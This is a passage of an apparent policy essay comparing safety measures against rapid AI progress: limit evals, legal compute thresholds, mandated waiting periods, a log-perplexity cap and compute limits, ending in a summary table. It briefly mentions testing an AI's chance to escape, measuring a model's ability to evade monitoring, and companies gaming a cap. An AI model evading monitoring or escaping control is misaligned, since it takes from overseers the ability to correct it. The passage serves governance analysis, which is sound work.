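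Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests of the relevant ability that someone could run within a year or so. For biological weapons, a limit eval might have the model guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. Most tests in 2024 were far easier, such as asking a model questions about weapons. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is harmless, but passing one shows little about whether it is dangerous. A model that passed a limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability, but there would be no harder practical test to run, so he thinks the company should then act as though the model may well have it.

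Karnofsky suggests limit evals partly as a backstop in case capabilities advance rapidly. They suit a sudden jump because they measure what the new model can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. However, they are slow. The laboratory trial in Massachusetts, which was close to a limit eval for biology, took eight weeks of work, and its results on mid-2025 models came out only in 2026. If progress became several times faster, such trials would always cover models no longer in use.

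To save money, Karnofsky would let companies use a cheaper test of one skill that the limit eval requires, since a model that lacks the skill should fail the limit eval too. This inference could be wrong after a paradigm change. A language model that cannot answer questions about virology probably cannot coach a novice in it. But a system of the kind Byrnes imagines might fail the same test because it had never read about viruses, then learn what it needed in a week.

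A limit eval for catastrophic loss of control is also hard to design, because a realistic test would give the AI a real chance to escape. Karnofsky's list instead includes a tripwire for the automation of AI research, which a company can measure in its ordinary work. This substitute is sensible for language models, but Byrnes expects a small human team to be enough to develop the next paradigm. If so, the tripwire might never go off.

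### Computation thresholds in law

Governments have had to regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, because that is easier to check than what the models can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later reinforcement learning. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must meet its heavier requirements, such as publishing a safety framework.

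SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Amodei, whose company supported it, argued in June 2026 that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. His plan would keep a computation threshold and require outside testers to examine models above it for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). The government could block unsafe releases.

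Laws of this kind assume that more training computation leads to more dangerous AI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were already turning to reasoning as another way to improve their models. DeepSeek's R1 had just roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics while using less training computation than the European threshold. The model underlying R1 uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each active weight and each token, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the threshold, and the reinforcement learning that followed added little.

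A new paradigm that needs little computation could fall much further below the thresholds. Byrnes's estimate for training a brain-like system, at most about 2 × 10²² operations, is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one. If the first such system needed 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, as Greenblatt thinks it might, it would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed both. Whether these laws would apply therefore depends on whether the new paradigm would need little computation, which is the premise on which the evidence is most evenly balanced.

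Defenders of computation thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training computation is easy to measure, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that a high threshold spares small companies. They would use it to select models for closer examination, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. The laws also allow for adjustments. The European Commission may classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and may change the threshold itself. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

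Another defence is that the biggest developers usually reach dangerous abilities first, as Pilz and colleagues argue, and their largest training runs would still cross the legal threshold. This is convincing for improvements to language models, which large companies quickly copy. It does not help if a modest training run is enough to cause a catastrophe. The Commission cannot classify a model it does not know about, and a threshold 500 times lower would also cover a great many harmless models.

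### Making companies wait

By late 2026 the debate had moved from testing models to slowing their development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider control over the pace of development. For the speed limit, he recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, The Straits Times, 2026).

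Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

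The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, while waits of the length Amodei recommends to lawmakers would total 12 to 18 months.

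A fixed wait does have one advantage in that it matters more as progress gets faster. If each doubling of software quality comes with a new model and takes four and a half months, a 14-day wait makes each doubling take about 10% longer. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes only two weeks, so the same wait could double that time, and a 75-day wait could make it more than six times as long. These are upper limits, because the previous model could continue doing research during the wait.

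A wait is less useful after a single large jump, because the jump happens during training, before the wait begins. The wait would still stop the new model from immediately building a more powerful one, and would give people time to examine it. Sixty days is just enough for the laboratory part of a trial like the one in Massachusetts, but 14 days is too short. Anthropic's rule covers only research on improving future models, so the company could use the new model for other work during the 14 days, and some of that work could give a dangerous model access to important systems. A wait would also do nothing about a new method that people or older models discovered, or about a group that never agreed to wait.

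### A cap on log-perplexity

OpenAI proposes limiting how capable models may become. When Pachocki published the company's log-perplexity scores, he called for "common limits" based on these scores and other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

Capping log-perplexity has an advantage over counting computation. If somebody found a way to reach the same log-perplexity with a tenth of the computation, the new model might fall under a legal threshold for computation but would still count against the cap. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers log-perplexity for that reason, since greater efficiency seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Kaplan adds that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be, so a company could predict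 when it would reach a limit.

Kaplan nevertheless objected on 4 December to basing a limit on the score. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, summarises his three reasons. The score leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can shift it by changing how they train a model or format the test. A cap would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to improve AI.

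Anthropic's own models illustrate the first objection. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A cap set between those two losses would have allowed o3 and forbidden the less capable GPT-4.5.

Ivanov found that open-weight models kept 52% of their pace of improvement at a fixed log-perplexity, and concluded that a cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress. If everything relevant to the two thresholds slowed equally, a three-year warning interval would stretch to almost six years, or to between four and more than eight given the uncertainty in his estimate. But if METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before, a cap that left 52% of that speed would only bring their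 progress back to about its old pace.

The real slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably shift that money and those researchers to other parts of AI development. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That system could then probably build smarter AI despite the cap.

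They also discuss cheating. A model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinitely bad log-perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but it might be unclear whether a company was cheating if it trained its models to predict several tokens at once or divided text in an unusual way. A new paradigm would make this problem much harder, because a system that learned mainly by acting in the world might predict text badly however intelligent it was.

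A cap could cause the jump it is meant to prevent. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods without being allowed to use them fully. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a year under the cap would produce a sixfold unused gain. When the cap was lifted, or when a company broke it, the next training run could use the whole gain at once. That would exceed the fourfold step after which Anthropic's first policy required new tests. Somebody could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap because they think any delay is worthwhile unless the later burst does more harm than the delay did good, but they would much prefer to combine it with a limit on research into pretraining methods. Lifting the cap in small stages would also reduce the jump.

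*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would restrict how much computation companies may use to make AI more capable, whether through pretraining or reinforcement learning. Companies could use their remaining computation for safety. To keep the rule manageable, Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little computation as negligible. That is sensible for the way companies improve language models today, but it would exempt the kind of research that Byrnes worries about.

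Kaplan would rather track several things together: overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing AI's share of research work, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, and a jump that doesn't show up in one might show up in another. But measurement won't slow AI development until companies or governments agree on what to do when a number gets too high.

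### Which measures survive which kind of breakthrough

The table assumes that companies carry out each measure honestly. "Cheap new method" means one that would let a small group train very capable AI with little computation.

| Measure | Faster trend | Single large jump | Cheap new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving safety methods model by model | Works, with less time for each round | Fails | Fails outside the companies that do it |
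| Regular tests with a safety margin | Works until one interval's progress exceeds the margin | Finds the danger afterwards, which helps more against misuse | Works only where somebody tests |
| Limit evals | Work if they finish before the next model arrives | Work, after a delay of weeks | Work only where somebody tests, and cheap substitutes may mislead |
| Computation thresholds in law | Work as a filter | Work as a filter if the training run was large | Mostly fail |
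| Waiting period | Works, and matters more as progress gets faster | Delays the next jump but cannot prevent the first | Fails outside participating companies |
| Cap on log-perplexity | Slows progress by perhaps half | Can stop one in pretraining, misses others, and may cause one when lifted | Catches cheaper text prediction at participating companies, misses other kinds of AI |
| Limit on computation for improving AI | Works | Weak if the discovery came from small experiments | Mostly fails |

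Some of these measures would work better together. For example, a company could use a wait of 60 to 90 days to run a limit eval. That would be a reasonable response to a sudden jump at a large company, provided the company kept the new model away from important systems until it had the results.

A new method that needs little computation is harder to deal with, because these measures apply to known companies, large amounts of computation, or AI that predicts text. Safeguards at a big company would still matter if that company discovered the method or adopted it early. If a small group discovered it first, that group might be the only one able to test its system, and it would have to suspect the system was dangerous before it had any reason to.
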